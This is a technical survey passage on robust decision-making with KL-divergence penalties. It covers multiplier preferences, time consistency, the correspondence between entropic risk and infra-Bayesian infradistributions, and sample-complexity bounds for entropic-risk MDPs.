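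Strzalecki proved that a variational agent satisfies the sure-thing principle exactly when its penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence from some nominal model P, with expected utility as the limiting case. The theorem assumes at least three disjoint events that matter to the agent, and a technical axiom for infinite state spaces. In the proof, the sure-thing principle implies that the agent ranks acts by E_P[φ(u(f))] for some increasing function φ. Weak certainty independence implies that adding a constant k to every utility never changes the ranking, so φ(x + k) must be a rescaled and shifted copy of φ(x) for every k. Only linear and exponential functions have that property. Uncertainty aversion makes φ concave, which leaves the linear case and −exp(−βx). The Gibbs identity then turns the exponential into a KL penalty.

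The agent's choices determine P uniquely, and they determine β once the units of utility are fixed. Doubling all utilities halves β.

### What can an observer infer?

An observer who sees only an agent's bets on uncertain events cannot tell whether the agent distrusts its model and plans against an adversary, or trusts the model and is more averse to risk. The entropic value is an increasing function of E_P[−exp(−βu(f))], so a multiplier agent ranks these bets exactly as an expected-utility agent with the more concave utility function −exp(−βu) would.

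Lotteries with known odds distinguish them. Suppose a second urn holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. At β = 1, the multiplier agent values a bet on this urn at 0.5 and a bet on the urn of unknown composition at 0.380, although its nominal probability of winning is one half for either bet. Ellsberg described this preference, and no expected-utility agent can have it. Strzalecki uses it to measure β. The sure amount that an agent accepts in place of a bet on the known urn identifies the curvature of u, and the amount it accepts for the unknown urn then identifies β.

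Transitions are usually the only source of uncertainty in an MDP, so a cautious policy is not enough to determine why the agent is cautious. The agent's own randomization can serve as a second source. In the earlier example, a coin toss between the two arms was worth 0.671 if the adversary could not bias the coin and 0.656 if it could. An agent that dislikes all risk equally values the toss at 0.656.

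### Keeping to a plan

An agent that acts repeatedly has a preference at every point where it learns something. These preferences are time-consistent if the agent never makes a plan that it will later want to change. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, find the condition on penalties that guarantees this. In the notation used here, it is

c_t(Q) = γ Σ Q(G) c_{t+1}(Q_G) + min { c_t(R) : R agrees with Q about the next period },

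where the sum runs over the events G that the agent might learn next period, and Q_G is Q updated on G by Bayes' rule.

The left side is the adversary's penalty for fixing the whole future now. On the right, the adversary picks the distribution with the lowest penalty among those with the same probabilities for next period, then incurs another penalty later to correct what follows. If the second route had a lower total penalty, the adversary would gain by planning one distribution and later switching to another. Maccheroni and colleagues call the equality of the two sides the no-gain condition, and they prove that the agent is time-consistent exactly when its imagined adversary is.

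The KL divergence meets the condition because of its chain rule. The R with the smallest penalty keeps the nominal probabilities after next period, so its divergence is only the next-period divergence, and adding the expected later divergence gives the full divergence of Q. Since the condition discounts later penalties by γ, the weight on the divergence must grow by a factor of 1/γ each period, so c_t(Q) is γ^(−t) KL(Q||P)/β. At date t, the agent's risk aversion is therefore βγ^t. In Jaquette's example, an agent whose β falls to 1/4 after the first cycle would carry out the plan that an agent with a constant β abandons.

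The penalized robust MDP keeps β constant and is also time-consistent, but for a different reason. Maccheroni and colleagues show that any convex one-period penalties, summed with discounting over time, satisfy the no-gain condition. A one-step χ² penalty would therefore work as well as KL. Their theorems cover finitely many periods and states.

The choice of KL matters when a single divergence applies to the whole future at once. The χ² divergence then violates time consistency, because it weights deviations after an event G by Q(G)²/P(G) instead of the required Q(G). If the adversary raises the probability of G from 0.1 to 0.2, deviations after G have a weight of 0.4 if it commits to them now and 0.2 if it waits. Waiting therefore carries a smaller penalty, so the corresponding mean-variance agent makes plans it will not keep. *Law Invariant Risk Measures and Information Divergences* (2015)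 studies divergences whose chain rule holds only as an inequality and relates them to weaker forms of time consistency.

Time consistency alone allows an agent to care about how the uncertainty about a payoff is resolved, as well as how likely each amount is. For example, suppose an agent values a gamble by its average payoff over the worst half of outcomes, weighted by probability, and the gamble pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. If a single draw determines the payoff, the gamble is worth 0.5. If two fair coins determine it, with 0 only when both land tails, applying the rule at each toss gives a value of 0. The entropic value at β = 1 is 0.643 in both cases.

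An evaluation is law-invariant if it depends only on the probability of each amount. *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) considers a setting with no discounting and a fresh continuous random draw each period. It proves that every law-invariant, time-consistent risk measure in this setting is entropic, provided it assigns positive risk to any possible loss. The only coherent ones are the two limiting cases, the plain expectation and the worst case. The proof starts with a small even bet and finds the sure payment that makes the agent indifferent to taking the bet. This payment determines β. Repeating the bet with the payment included produces a random walk that the agent always values at its current level. Stopping the walk at suitable times can approximate the distribution of any bounded payoff, and law invariance then lets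 the value of the stopped walk be applied to that payoff.

Discounting breaks the link between the two properties. Strzalecki (2013) studies recursive preferences of the form Vₜ = u(cₜ) + γ I(Vₜ₊₁), where cₜ is consumption and I is a certainty equivalent, and the penalized MDP has this form. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives 1 or nothing at date 2. The prospect is worth 0.317 today if the coin lands at date 1 and 0.308 if it lands at date 2, although the payment and its date are the same. The agent prefers to learn the result early because the payment is still one period away at date 1, so discounting makes the stakes smaller when the coin lands.

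### Penalty or constraint?

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider concluded that time consistency requires a maxmin agent's set of models to be rectangular. When penalties are zero or infinite, the no-gain condition reduces to their condition. By this standard, a KL ball around whole trajectories is a poor model of a decision maker, since it can lead the agent to revise its plans. Hansen and Sargent keep KL and avoid the problem with a penalty or with the extra state variable described earlier. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* uses a dynamic version of variational preferences.

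The results of Maccheroni and colleagues remove time consistency as an objection to the penalty, so the remaining choice is between two axioms. A constrained agent obeys certainty independence but may violate the sure-thing principle, while a penalized agent obeys the sure-thing principle but may violate certainty independence. A variational agent can satisfy both axioms only if it maximizes expected utility, because together they require a KL penalty that is always either zero or infinite.

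The penalized agent's sensitivity to stakes is the harder feature to defend if β measures doubt about a model. Multiplying every payoff by five gives no new reason to doubt the model, but it moves the adversary's chosen distribution further from the model. A defender can reply that the adversary is only a device for finding cautious policies, and that caution may reasonably rise with the stakes. As Strzalecki notes, economists too choose the penalty because it is easier to work with.

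### Doubting a whole set of models

So far the agent has doubted a single nominal model. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, consider an agent with a set M of models, each with some scientific motivation, who suspects that none of them is right. The penalty on Q is its divergence from the nearest model in M. With the KL divergence, the value of an act is

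V(f) = min over P in M of { −(1/β) log E_P[exp(−βu(f))] },

the lowest entropic value that any model in M gives it.

Suppose M contains the two tiger models, with extinction probabilities of 0.08 and 0.2. A maxmin agent values doing nothing at 0.8. For the agent of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the adversary incurs a penalty only when it leaves M. At β = 1 this agent values doing nothing at 0.705, because the adversary starts from the worse model and raises the extinction probability to about 0.40, incurring a penalty of 0.109.

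Their axioms describe two rankings of acts. The first covers comparisons the agent can justify. It ranks f above g only if f has a higher penalized value under every model in M, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second describes what the agent actually chooses. It agrees with the first wherever the first ranks a pair, and otherwise places a sure outcome above an uncertain act. This caution is why the objective takes the minimum over M.

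Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also prove that, within their framework, an agent that satisfies certainty independence must use the maximin rule over M. It then fully trusts its models as a group and is cautious only about which of them is correct. Enlarging M would protect an agent that lacks this trust, but it would give models added only as a precaution the same standing as models backed by evidence, and the framework is meant to distinguish the two. The theory is static. To avoid questions of dynamic consistency, they assume in their main example that an investor commits to a plan at date 0.

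### What happens to the fear of a wrong model as data arrive?

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets β respond to evidence. The agent has a prior over a set of models and updates it by Bayes' rule. It values each action by averaging the entropic values under the models, where Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take the minimum. After t observations, its risk aversion is

βₜ = (1/(ct)) log( highest likelihood under any alternative / highest likelihood under the agent's models ),

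where c is a positive constant and the alternatives include distributions outside the agent's set. If one of the models is correct, βₜ goes to zero. Otherwise it approaches the KL divergence of the true distribution from the best-fitting model, divided by c.

Lanzani gives an example in which ordinary Bayesian learning does badly. Each round, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 1, and staying out pays 0. The agent considers two models, in which the probability of heads is 0.9 or 0.4, but the true probability is 0.6. It comes to believe the 0.4 model, which has the smaller divergence from the truth (0.081 against 0.311), so it ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 a round on average. Under Lanzani's rule, βₜ approaches 0.081/c. Given the 0.4 model, a bet on tails has a positive entropic value only while β is below log 1.5 ≈ 0.405. The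 agent therefore learns to stay out if c is less than 0.2.

Lanzani proves more generally that for each decision problem of a certain kind, some c makes the rule achieve two goals. The agent earns on average at least about what its safest action guarantees, and it does nearly as well as possible when its models are nearly right. In some problems, no rule can achieve both goals if its β is of a smaller or larger order than the average log-likelihood ratio. The positive result requires one model to fit best regardless of the agent's actions, which excludes bandit problems, where data from one arm can leave the agent with wrong beliefs about another. It also requires the outcomes of each action to follow a fixed distribution, so no adversary generates the data, even though the agent's objective guards against one.

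If a misspecified agent settles on one action, that action depends on how quickly the agent's concern β responds to failures of fit. If β is of a smaller order than the average log-likelihood ratio, the agent ends up maximizing expected utility under its best-fitting models. If β is of a larger order, the agent ends up using a maximin rule over every distribution that its models do not rule out entirely. Under Lanzani's rule, the agent keeps a KL penalty indefinitely, with β set by how badly its best models fit the data its action generates. If one of its models exactly describes the results of the action it settles on, the agent loses its concern and maximizes expected utility, though it may still be wrong about actions it no longer tries.

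Behaviour may never settle on a single policy. In Lanzani's application to monetary policy, a central bank's model accurately predicts the effects of a conservative policy but doesn't capture the extra variability of inflation under an aggressive one. While the bank is conservative, its model fits well, so βₜ falls and the aggressive policy becomes more attractive. The aggressive policy then produces data that the model fits poorly, so βₜ rises and the bank returns to the conservative policy. For small enough c, no single policy is stable. If the share of time spent on each policy converges, its limit is a mixture that makes the bank indifferent between the two.

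## In what sense is the penalized objective a non-crisp infradistribution?

Decision theorists derive the penalty from an agent's choices. Infra-Bayesian theorists reach the same formula by generalizing expected value to describe hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified. They call this generalized expectation an infradistribution. The entropic value meets the definition on any finite state space. It isn't crisp, because its adversary incurs different penalties for different distributions, but it treats sure payoffs as an ordinary expectation does.

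### Functionals and sets of pairs

Take a space X of outcomes, such as the possible next states, and call any bounded continuous function f from X to the real numbers a payoff. In its functional form, an infradistribution is a rule h that gives every payoff a value h(f) and meets five conditions:

- Monotonicity: raising the payoff in some outcomes never lowers its value.
- Concavity: a blend of two payoffs is worth at least the same blend of their values.
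- Normalization: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for constant payoffs.
- Lipschitz continuity: for some constant L, changing a payoff by at most d everywhere changes its value by at most Ld.
- Compact almost-support: for every ε > 0 there is a compact set C of outcomes such that changing a payoff by at most d outside C, and not at all inside it, changes its value by at most εd.

An ordinary expectation meets all five and is also linear. Infradistributions relax linearity to concavity, which leaves room for an adversary.

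The set form describes that adversary's options. It is a set H of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure and b ≥ 0 is an offset, a guaranteed amount of utility. A measure is like a probability distribution, except that its total mass λ may differ from 1. The adversary picks the pair that gives the lowest total:

h(f) = inf over (m, b) in H of { m(f) + b },

where m(f) is the sum or integral of f weighted by m. H has to be closed and convex, and if it contains (m, b) it must also contain m with every higher offset. All the measures must lie within one compact set. Normalization requires that some pair has b = 0, that some pair has λ + b = 1, and that no pair has a smaller λ + b.

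The two forms carry the same information. Given h, the set H consists of all pairs with

b ≥ sup over f of { h(f) − m(f) }.

The same duality recovers a penalty from a convex risk measure.

An adversary never gains from a higher offset than it needs, so only the minimal points of H affect any value. These are the pairs with the lowest offset that H allows for their measure. The main types of infradistribution correspond to simple conditions on them:

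| Type | Condition on h, for all a ≥ 0 and all c | Minimal points |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenous | h(af) = a h(f) | b = 0 |
| Cohomogenous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a h(1 + f) | λ + b = 1 |
| C-additive | h(c + f) = c + h(f) | λ = 1 |
| Crisp | h(c + af) = c + a h(f) | λ = 1 and b = 0 |
| Sharp | h(f) is the minimum of f over a compact set C | every probability distribution on C, with b = 0 |

A homogenous infradistribution is a set of measures without offsets. In a cohomogenous one, the offset replaces any missing mass, as if the agent received a payoff of 1 whenever the experiment failed to start. A C-additive one uses only probability distributions but may attach offsets to them. Any two of these conditions force the mass λ to be 1 and the offset b to be 0, so an infradistribution that meets two of them is crisp and also meets the third. A crisp infradistribution is a credal set, and a sharp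 one is the credal set of an adversary who can choose any outcome in C.

### Checking the entropic value

Let X be finite, with nominal probabilities P, and let

h(f) = −(1/β) log E_P[exp(−βf)].

The function h is monotone because raising f lowers exp(−βf), which raises h. By the Gibbs identity, h(f) is the minimum over Q of E_Q[f] + KL(Q||P)/β. Each of these expressions is affine in f, so their minimum is concave. Adding a constant c to f multiplies the expectation of exp(−βf) by exp(−βc), which adds c to h after taking the logarithm and dividing by −β. So h is C-additive, and h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 follow.

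The Lipschitz constant is 1, which follows from monotonicity and C-additivity, as it did for risk measures. Compact almost-support holds automatically because a finite space is compact.

The entropic value is not homogeneous, so it is not crisp. At β = 1 the risky arm is worth 0.841, but multiplying its payoff by five raises the value only to 2.24, while homogeneity would require 4.21. The value is C-additive, so it can't be cohomogenous either. The only exception is a nominal model that puts all its probability on a single outcome, which leaves the adversary nothing to change.

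The set form of the entropic value is

H = { (Q, b) : Q is a probability distribution and b ≥ KL(Q||P)/β }.

If a measure m has mass λ ≠ 1, a constant payoff c gives h(c) − m(c) = (1 − λ)c. This grows without limit as c goes to +∞ (if λ < 1) or −∞ (if λ > 1), so no finite offset is large enough. For a probability distribution Q, the Gibbs identity gives h(f) − E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q||P)/β for every f. The payoff f = −(1/β) log(Q/P) reaches this bound if Q has the same support as P, and a limiting argument covers the other cases.

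The offsets of the minimal points are thus the adversary's penalties, and only the nominal model has an offset of zero.

Suppose an agent can stake any amount x up to 1 on heads at even odds. If its belief is crisp, given by a credal set, the value of the bet is proportional to x, so the best stake is either 0 or 1. An entropic agent with a nominal probability of heads of 0.6 and β = 1 instead values the bet at −log(0.6e^(−x) + 0.4e^x), which is highest at x = ½ log 1.5 ≈ 0.203. At that stake, the adversary lowers the probability of heads to one half, and at a larger stake it would lower it further.

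### Large β and large spaces

As β grows, the offsets shrink to zero for every distribution on the support of P, the set of outcomes with positive nominal probability. The limit is the sharp infradistribution whose set C is that support. If p is the smallest positive nominal probability, the earlier bound of log(1/p)/β on the gap between the entropic value and the worst payoff holds for every payoff function. With p = 0.08 and β = 100 in the tiger example, the gap is at most about 0.025.

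As β goes to 0, every offset except that of P goes to infinity, leaving the ordinary expectation under P. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the gap between the penalized value and this expectation by β/8. The entropic family is therefore crisp only in its two limits, where it becomes the single distribution P as β goes to 0 and the set of all distributions on the support of P as β goes to infinity.

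The fifth condition can fail on an infinite space. In a counterexample constructed for this report, the outcome is the number n of fair coin tosses up to and including the first head, so P(n) = 2^(−n) and the compact sets are the finite ones. Let C be the numbers from 1 to 10, and suppose a payoff of zero everywhere is replaced by one that is zero on C and −100 outside it. The nominal probability of leaving C is 1/1024, so the ordinary expectation changes by about 0.1. At β = 1 the entropic value changes by about 93.1, which is 93% of the change in the payoff. A larger loss brings this share arbitrarily close to 100%, and the same happens for any other finite C, so no compact set satisfies the condition for any ε below 1.

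The argument needs only a nominal model that, for every compact set, gives some probability to outcomes outside it. On the set side, the adversary can put all its probability on a single n for an offset of n log 2. These distributions move off to infinity as n grows, so no compact set contains them all.

The theory of risk measures uses a weaker condition. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, call a risk measure tight if, for a sure payoff of any given size, losing the payoff outside a large enough compact set barely changes the risk. The compact set may depend on the size of the payoff. The entropic risk measure is tight in this sense. On complete separable metric spaces, tightness implies that the distributions with a penalty of at most c lie in a compact set of distributions, which may depend on c. An infradistribution needs a single compact set that contains all distributions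 with finite penalty.

The difficulty disappears when payoffs are bounded. If all payoffs lie between 0 and B, and P gives probability p to leaving C, then changing a payoff by at most d outside C changes its entropic value by at most p e^(βB) d. A large enough C makes this bound as small as required, although e^(βB) is about 22,000 when β = 1 and B = 10, the highest possible value at γ = 0.9. The difficulty doesn't arise in finite-state MDPs, because even their infinite histories form a compact space.

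### The same objects in four literatures

Statisticians, decision theorists and financial mathematicians have studied functionals of this kind. Kosoy and Pathak trace the term "credal set" to Levi and credit Walley with a general theory of imprecise probability based on such sets. Föllmer and Knispel note that coherent risk measures also appear in robust statistics, where Huber called them upper expectations. They identify coherent risk measures with the preferences of Gilboa and Schmeidler, and convex ones with those of Maccheroni and colleagues.

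Setting h = −ρ for a risk measure ρ with ρ(0) = 0 extends the match to infradistributions. The rule that a sure amount lowers risk by exactly that amount then becomes C-additivity. On a finite space the correspondence is exact:

| Adversary's penalty | Infradistribution | Risk measure | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on a credal set, infinite outside it | Crisp | Coherent | Maxmin expected utility |
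| Any convex, lower semicontinuous penalty with minimum zero | C-additive | Convex | Variational |
| KL(Q‖P)/β | C-additive, generally not crisp | Entropic | Multiplier |
| Zero for every distribution on a set C | Sharp | Largest loss on C | Worst outcome in C |

The table excludes infradistributions whose minimal points have λ ≠ 1, because they don't value a constant payoff c at c.

Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, object to coherent risk measures because they treat an acceptable position as acceptable at any scale. They also show how a coherent measure can turn into a merely convex one. Suppose a firm uses a coherent measure but can hedge with other assets up to a trading limit. The limit matters more for large positions, so the risk after hedging is no longer proportional to the position's size. In infra-Bayesian terms, the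 firm starts with a credal set and ends up with an offset for each distribution Q in it, equal to the highest expected gain from a permitted hedge under Q. Offsets can therefore arise without any doubt about a nominal model.

### A guarantee that varies with the truth

A credal set has a clear meaning as a hypothesis because the true distribution either belongs to it or doesn't, but offsets are harder to interpret. In an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, one participant worried that a set of measure-offset pairs merely rationalizes an agent's behaviour, when some fact about the world ought to determine it.

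Kosoy reads a hypothesis as a guarantee. A crisp hypothesis gives a lower bound on expected utility if the true distribution is in the set, and no bound otherwise. A non-crisp hypothesis gives a bound that varies with the true distribution, so it describes a fuzzy set, to which distributions can belong in varying degrees. Kosoy adds that this reading is literal for homogenous, cohomogenous and C-additive infradistributions, because each has a formal membership function.

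For the entropic value, the guarantee is the Gibbs identity rearranged. If the true distribution is Q, then

E_Q[f] ≥ h(f) − KL(Q||P)/β.

The next table compares this bound for the risky arm at β = 1 with the guarantee from a KL ball of radius 0.073.

| True chance of winning | Expected payoff | Entropic guarantee | Guarantee from the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.841 | 0.768 |
| 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.768 |
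| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.688 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.331 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | −0.521 | none |

The entropic guarantee is higher when the nominal model is right and weakens gradually as the true model moves away from the nominal one. It is exact at the adversary's choice, 0.768. In the last row it holds but is uninformative, because the arm's reward is never below 0.

The inequality holds for every Q, so no world makes an entropic hypothesis false. This is awkward for learning, because a learner with several entropic hypotheses can only look for the one that gives the best guarantee in the world it is in, whereas with several credal sets it could look for those that contain the truth.

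*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops the fuzzy reading for a different type of hypothesis. Its basic object is a closed, convex set of contributions, which are measures with total mass at most 1. The set contains every contribution below one of its members. The membership of a distribution Q is the largest p for which pQ is in the set. The agent minimizes the largest expected loss over the set. If that largest expected loss is 0.1 and the true distribution has membership ½, the expected loss under the true distribution is at most 0.2.

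Here membership divides the bound, whereas a KL offset is subtracted from it. Replacing losses between 0 and 1 with rewards turns each contribution into a pair with λ + b = 1, so these hypotheses are cohomogenous. The post interprets the missing mass as the probability of a logical contradiction and uses it to model perfect predictors. If the agent acts against the prediction, no mass remains. A C-additive hypothesis can't represent this, because all its measures have mass 1.

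### Chaining steps together

An MDP needs an infradistribution for every state and action, and a way to combine them into one over whole histories. Infra-Bayesian theory calls a family of infradistributions K(x), one for each starting point x, an infrakernel, provided the family varies continuously with x. The semidirect product of an infradistribution h over x with an infrakernel K from x to y is

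(h ⋉ K)(f) = h( x ↦ K(x)( y ↦ f(x, y) ) ).

The inner part finds the worst case for y given x, and the outer part finds the worst case for x, taking into account the worst case for y that follows each x.

Fix a deterministic policy, and let K(s) be the entropic value under the nominal probabilities of the next state. For the total reward over three states, C-additivity lets us move each reward out of the steps that come after it:

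r(s₀) + K(s₀)[ r(s₁) + K(s₁)[ r(s₂) ] ].

This is the nested recursion for undiscounted entropic risk. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) treats the same kernel as a conditional entropic risk measure, which assigns a position a new risk value at each date based on the information available by then.

In the set representation, the adversary picks a pair for the first step and another pair for each possible result of that step. The combined offset is the first offset plus the average of the later offsets under the adversary's probabilities. For KL penalties with the same β, this equals the penalty on whole trajectories by the chain rule, so chaining entropic kernels produces another entropic infradistribution.

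Discounting requires adjusting the risk aversion, because a factor γ can't simply move in or out of a non-crisp kernel. The entropic value of V at risk aversion β, multiplied by γ, equals the entropic value of γV at risk aversion β/γ. The discounted penalized MDP is therefore a semidirect product in which the kernel for the move from time t to t+1 has risk aversion β/γ^(t+1).

An infinite product takes more care to define, because a payoff can depend on infinitely many steps. Its value is the limit, as n goes to infinity, of the value computed by cutting the history off after n steps and assuming the worst about the remainder. This is useful only if later steps don't change the value of payoffs that depend only on earlier ones. C-additive kernels meet this condition, because a payoff that depends only on past steps is constant with respect to the next kernel, and a C-additive kernel leaves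 constants unchanged.

Without C-additivity, steps that have no bearing on the payoff can still change its value. For example, the infradistribution K(f) = min{ 3f(0), f(1) } on two outcomes meets all five conditions. Under K, a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1, but a sure payoff of −1 is worth −3. Chaining K with itself makes the latter worth −9, and after ten irrelevant steps it is worth −59,049. This cannot happen with C-additive kernels, and the infinite product is known to exist for them. Whether a weaker condition would suffice is an open question. The kernels of a finite-state penalized MDP are all C-additive, even when their risk aversion grows with time.

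### How updating creates offsets

Offsets also appear when an agent with a crisp belief makes an observation. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent that updates such beliefs. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent removes them from each measure and adds the payoff they would have contributed to that measure's offset. It then shifts and rescales all the measure-offset pairs together to restore h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

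Suppose a conservation group's credal set contains two tiger models, A and B, and all their mixtures. The probability of drought is 0.5 under A and 0.1 under B. Without a drought, the tigers are certain to survive. In a drought, tigers left where they are survive with probability 0.8 under A and 0.5 under B, while relocated tigers survive with probability 0.7 under both. Survival is worth 1, and the group can see the weather before deciding whether to relocate the tigers.

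| Evaluation | Leave the tigers | Relocate them |
|---|---|---|
| Planning before the season | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| After a drought, applying Bayes' rule to each model | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| After a drought, infra-Bayesian update | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Before the season, the group plans to leave the tigers in place. If it then applies Bayes' rule to each model separately, it abandons that plan when a drought occurs, because B's pessimistic predictions for drought years now get full weight even though B assigned drought a low probability.

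Under the infra-Bayesian update, A keeps mass 1 and offset 0, while B has mass 0.2 and offset 0.8. Because of its large offset, B no longer determines the worst case, so the group carries out its plan. The belief was crisp before the update and is cohomogenous after it. Kosoy says that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, expressed through preferences over actions.

The entropic value needs less bookkeeping. If f is the payoff when event L occurs and g is the payoff when it doesn't, the combined value is

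−(1/β) log( P(L) E_P[exp(−βf) | L] + P(not L) E_P[exp(−βg) | not L] ).

For any fixed g, this quantity increases with the entropic value of f under P conditioned on L. The sure-thing principle therefore holds, so an agent can update the nominal model by Bayes' rule, ignore the branch that did not happen, and still rank its options as it did beforehand. For a general credal set, g can change the ranking, so the agent has to remember g.

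Aryal and colleagues store only the corners of the set of minimal points, and their update never creates new ones. But an entropic infradistribution over two or more possible outcomes has infinitely many corners, because the KL divergence is strictly convex, so no minimal point is a mixture of others. A program would have to store P and β instead and use the formula.

Kosoy has said it is unclear how general infradistributions need to be. Cohomogenous infradistributions seem to work better than crisp ones for infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends the theory to agents that reason about themselves as part of the physical world. For the theory's logic, each type has advantages. Early results on learning instead pointed towards affine infradistributions, a narrower class than the crisp ones, consisting of credal sets defined by linear equations. Kosoy also considers good learning algorithms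 more important in practice than a good update rule. Kosoy does not name the C-additive class, which contains the KL penalty, as a candidate.

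## How many samples are needed when every state and action can be queried?

To plan with an entropic hypothesis, a learner must first estimate the nominal model P. The simplest data source to analyze is a generative model, a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a next state drawn from P(·|s,a). The learner can query a state without first reaching it, so the number of queries needed reflects only the statistical difficulty of the problem.

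### Counting and then planning

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, gave the first sample-complexity bounds for this problem. Their algorithm is called Model-Based ERM Q-Value Iteration, or MB-RS-QVI (ERM stands for entropic risk measure). It queries every state-action pair N times, for a total of T = NSA queries, and estimates P(s′|s,a) by the fraction of the N answers that were s′. It then plans as if this estimate P̂ were the true model, by repeating the update

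q(s,a) ← r(s,a) − (γ/β) log Σ P̂(s′|s,a) exp(−β maxₐ′ q(s′,a′)).

The action value q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Planning takes little computation, since 44 passes solve the estimated problem to within 0.1 when γ = 0.9. The remaining error comes from the difference between P̂ and P.

Every query returns a sample from the unknown nominal model P, so the algorithm learns the best penalized policy around P. It doesn't learn how the real world differs from P or what β should be.

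The theorems cover two tasks. In value learning, the algorithm must estimate every optimal action value to within ε. In policy learning, it must output an ε-optimal policy. In both tasks, it may fail with probability at most δ.

### Upper and lower bounds

No value exceeds 1/(1−γ), and the bounds grow exponentially in β times this number. Let

W = exp(β/(1−γ)).

Mortensen and Talebi proved that MB-RS-QVI succeeds at value learning with

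T ≥ 2SA log(2SA/δ) × γ²(W − 1)² / (ε²(1−γ)²β²)

queries. Bahrami and colleagues analyzed the same algorithm more tightly and proved that it succeeds with

T ≥ 8SA log(2SA/δ) (W − 1) max{ 1, 4γ²(1 − 1/W)/(ε²(1−γ)²β²), 2γ/(3ε(1−γ)β) }.

When ε is small, the middle term of the maximum is the largest, and the required number of samples grows in proportion to W instead of W², so the exponential factor falls from exp(2β/(1−γ)) to exp(β/(1−γ)). The newer bound has a larger constant, so for small ε it improves on the older one only if W is above 16.

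For policy learning, Bahrami and colleagues require

T ≥ SA (W − 1) min{ B₁, B₂ }, where

B₁ = log(4SA|Π|/δ) max{ 8, 72γ²(1 − 1/W)/(ε²(1−γ)²β²), 8γ/(ε(1−γ)β) },

B₂ = log(4SA/δ) max{ 8, 128γ⁴(1 − 1/W)/(ε²(1−γ)⁴β²), 32γ²/(3ε(1−γ)²β) }.

B₁ comes from estimating the value of every deterministic stationary policy at once. The number of these policies, |Π|, is at most A^S, so its logarithm contributes a factor of about S. B₂ comes from learning accurate values and then acting greedily on them. A policy that is greedy for values with error α can fall short of the optimum by 2γα/(1−γ), so the error in the values must be smaller than the error allowed in the policy. B₁ is usually smaller than B₂ when there are few states and larger when there are many.

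A better algorithm can't remove the exponential. Mortensen and Talebi proved that for small ε, every algorithm needs at least on the order of

SAγ²(W − 3) / (ε²β²)

queries for either task, up to logarithms. The upper bound for value learning is larger than this by a factor of 1/(1−γ)². The upper bound for policy learning has an additional factor of min{S, γ²/(1−γ)²}. Nobody has yet shown whether the upper bounds, the lower bounds or both are loose.

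The next table gives the number of queries per state-action pair for value learning with ε = 0.01, without constants and logarithms.

| β | γ | W | Ordinary MDP | Lower bound | Newer upper bound | Older upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 148 | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁸ | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 | 0.9 | 22,026 | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 22,026 | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 8.0 × 10⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 7.0 × 10¹⁵ |
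| 1 | 0.95 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 4.4 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10²³ |

Doubling β has the same effect on W as doubling the effective horizon, so a designer who wants a longer horizon with a similar number of samples has to lower β. The units of reward also matter, because multiplying every reward by ten while keeping β fixed raises W to the tenth power.

The bounds are less informative when β is close to zero. The lower bound becomes vacuous once β is below (1−γ) log 3. As β goes to zero, the newer upper bound for value learning approaches SAγ²/(ε²(1−γ)⁴), which is about 1/(1−γ) times the best possible rate for ordinary MDPs. The sharpest proofs for ordinary MDPs track the variance of the return from step to step, which is possible because the return is a sum of rewards. Mortensen and Talebi point out that these tools don't apply to the entropic value because it isn't linear.

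### Why rare transitions are expensive

To evaluate a fixed policy at a state-action pair, the learner has to estimate only one number,

h = E_P[exp(−βV(s′))],

where V is the policy's value function. The entropic value of the next state is −(1/β) log h, so accuracy depends on the relative error in h. A 1% error in h changes the entropic value by about 0.01/β. The same kind of error can occur at every later step, and discounting limits the total to γ/(1−γ) times the largest single error.

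The quantity exp(−βV) ranges from 1/W for the best possible next state to 1 for the worst. If most next states are nearly perfect, h is close to 1/W. A worthless next state counts W times as much in the average as a perfect one. This is exponential tilting again, since the adversary can multiply the odds of a worthless next state by up to W. A learner that has never seen such a state cannot account for it, so it overestimates the value.

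The older analysis bounds the error in h with Hoeffding's inequality, which allows an error of about 1/√N however small h is. Dividing by the smallest possible h, which is 1/W, gives a relative error of W/√N, so N has to be on the order of W². Bahrami and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which gives a smaller error bound when the variance is small. The Bhatia–Davis inequality limits the variance of exp(−βV) to at most (1 − h)(h − 1/W), so a small h also means a small variance. The variance divided by h² is never more than (W − 1)²/(4W), or about W/4, so N only has to be on the order of W. Essakine and Vernade (2026) had used the same variance bound in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* for episodic problems, where the learner must reach a state to observe it.

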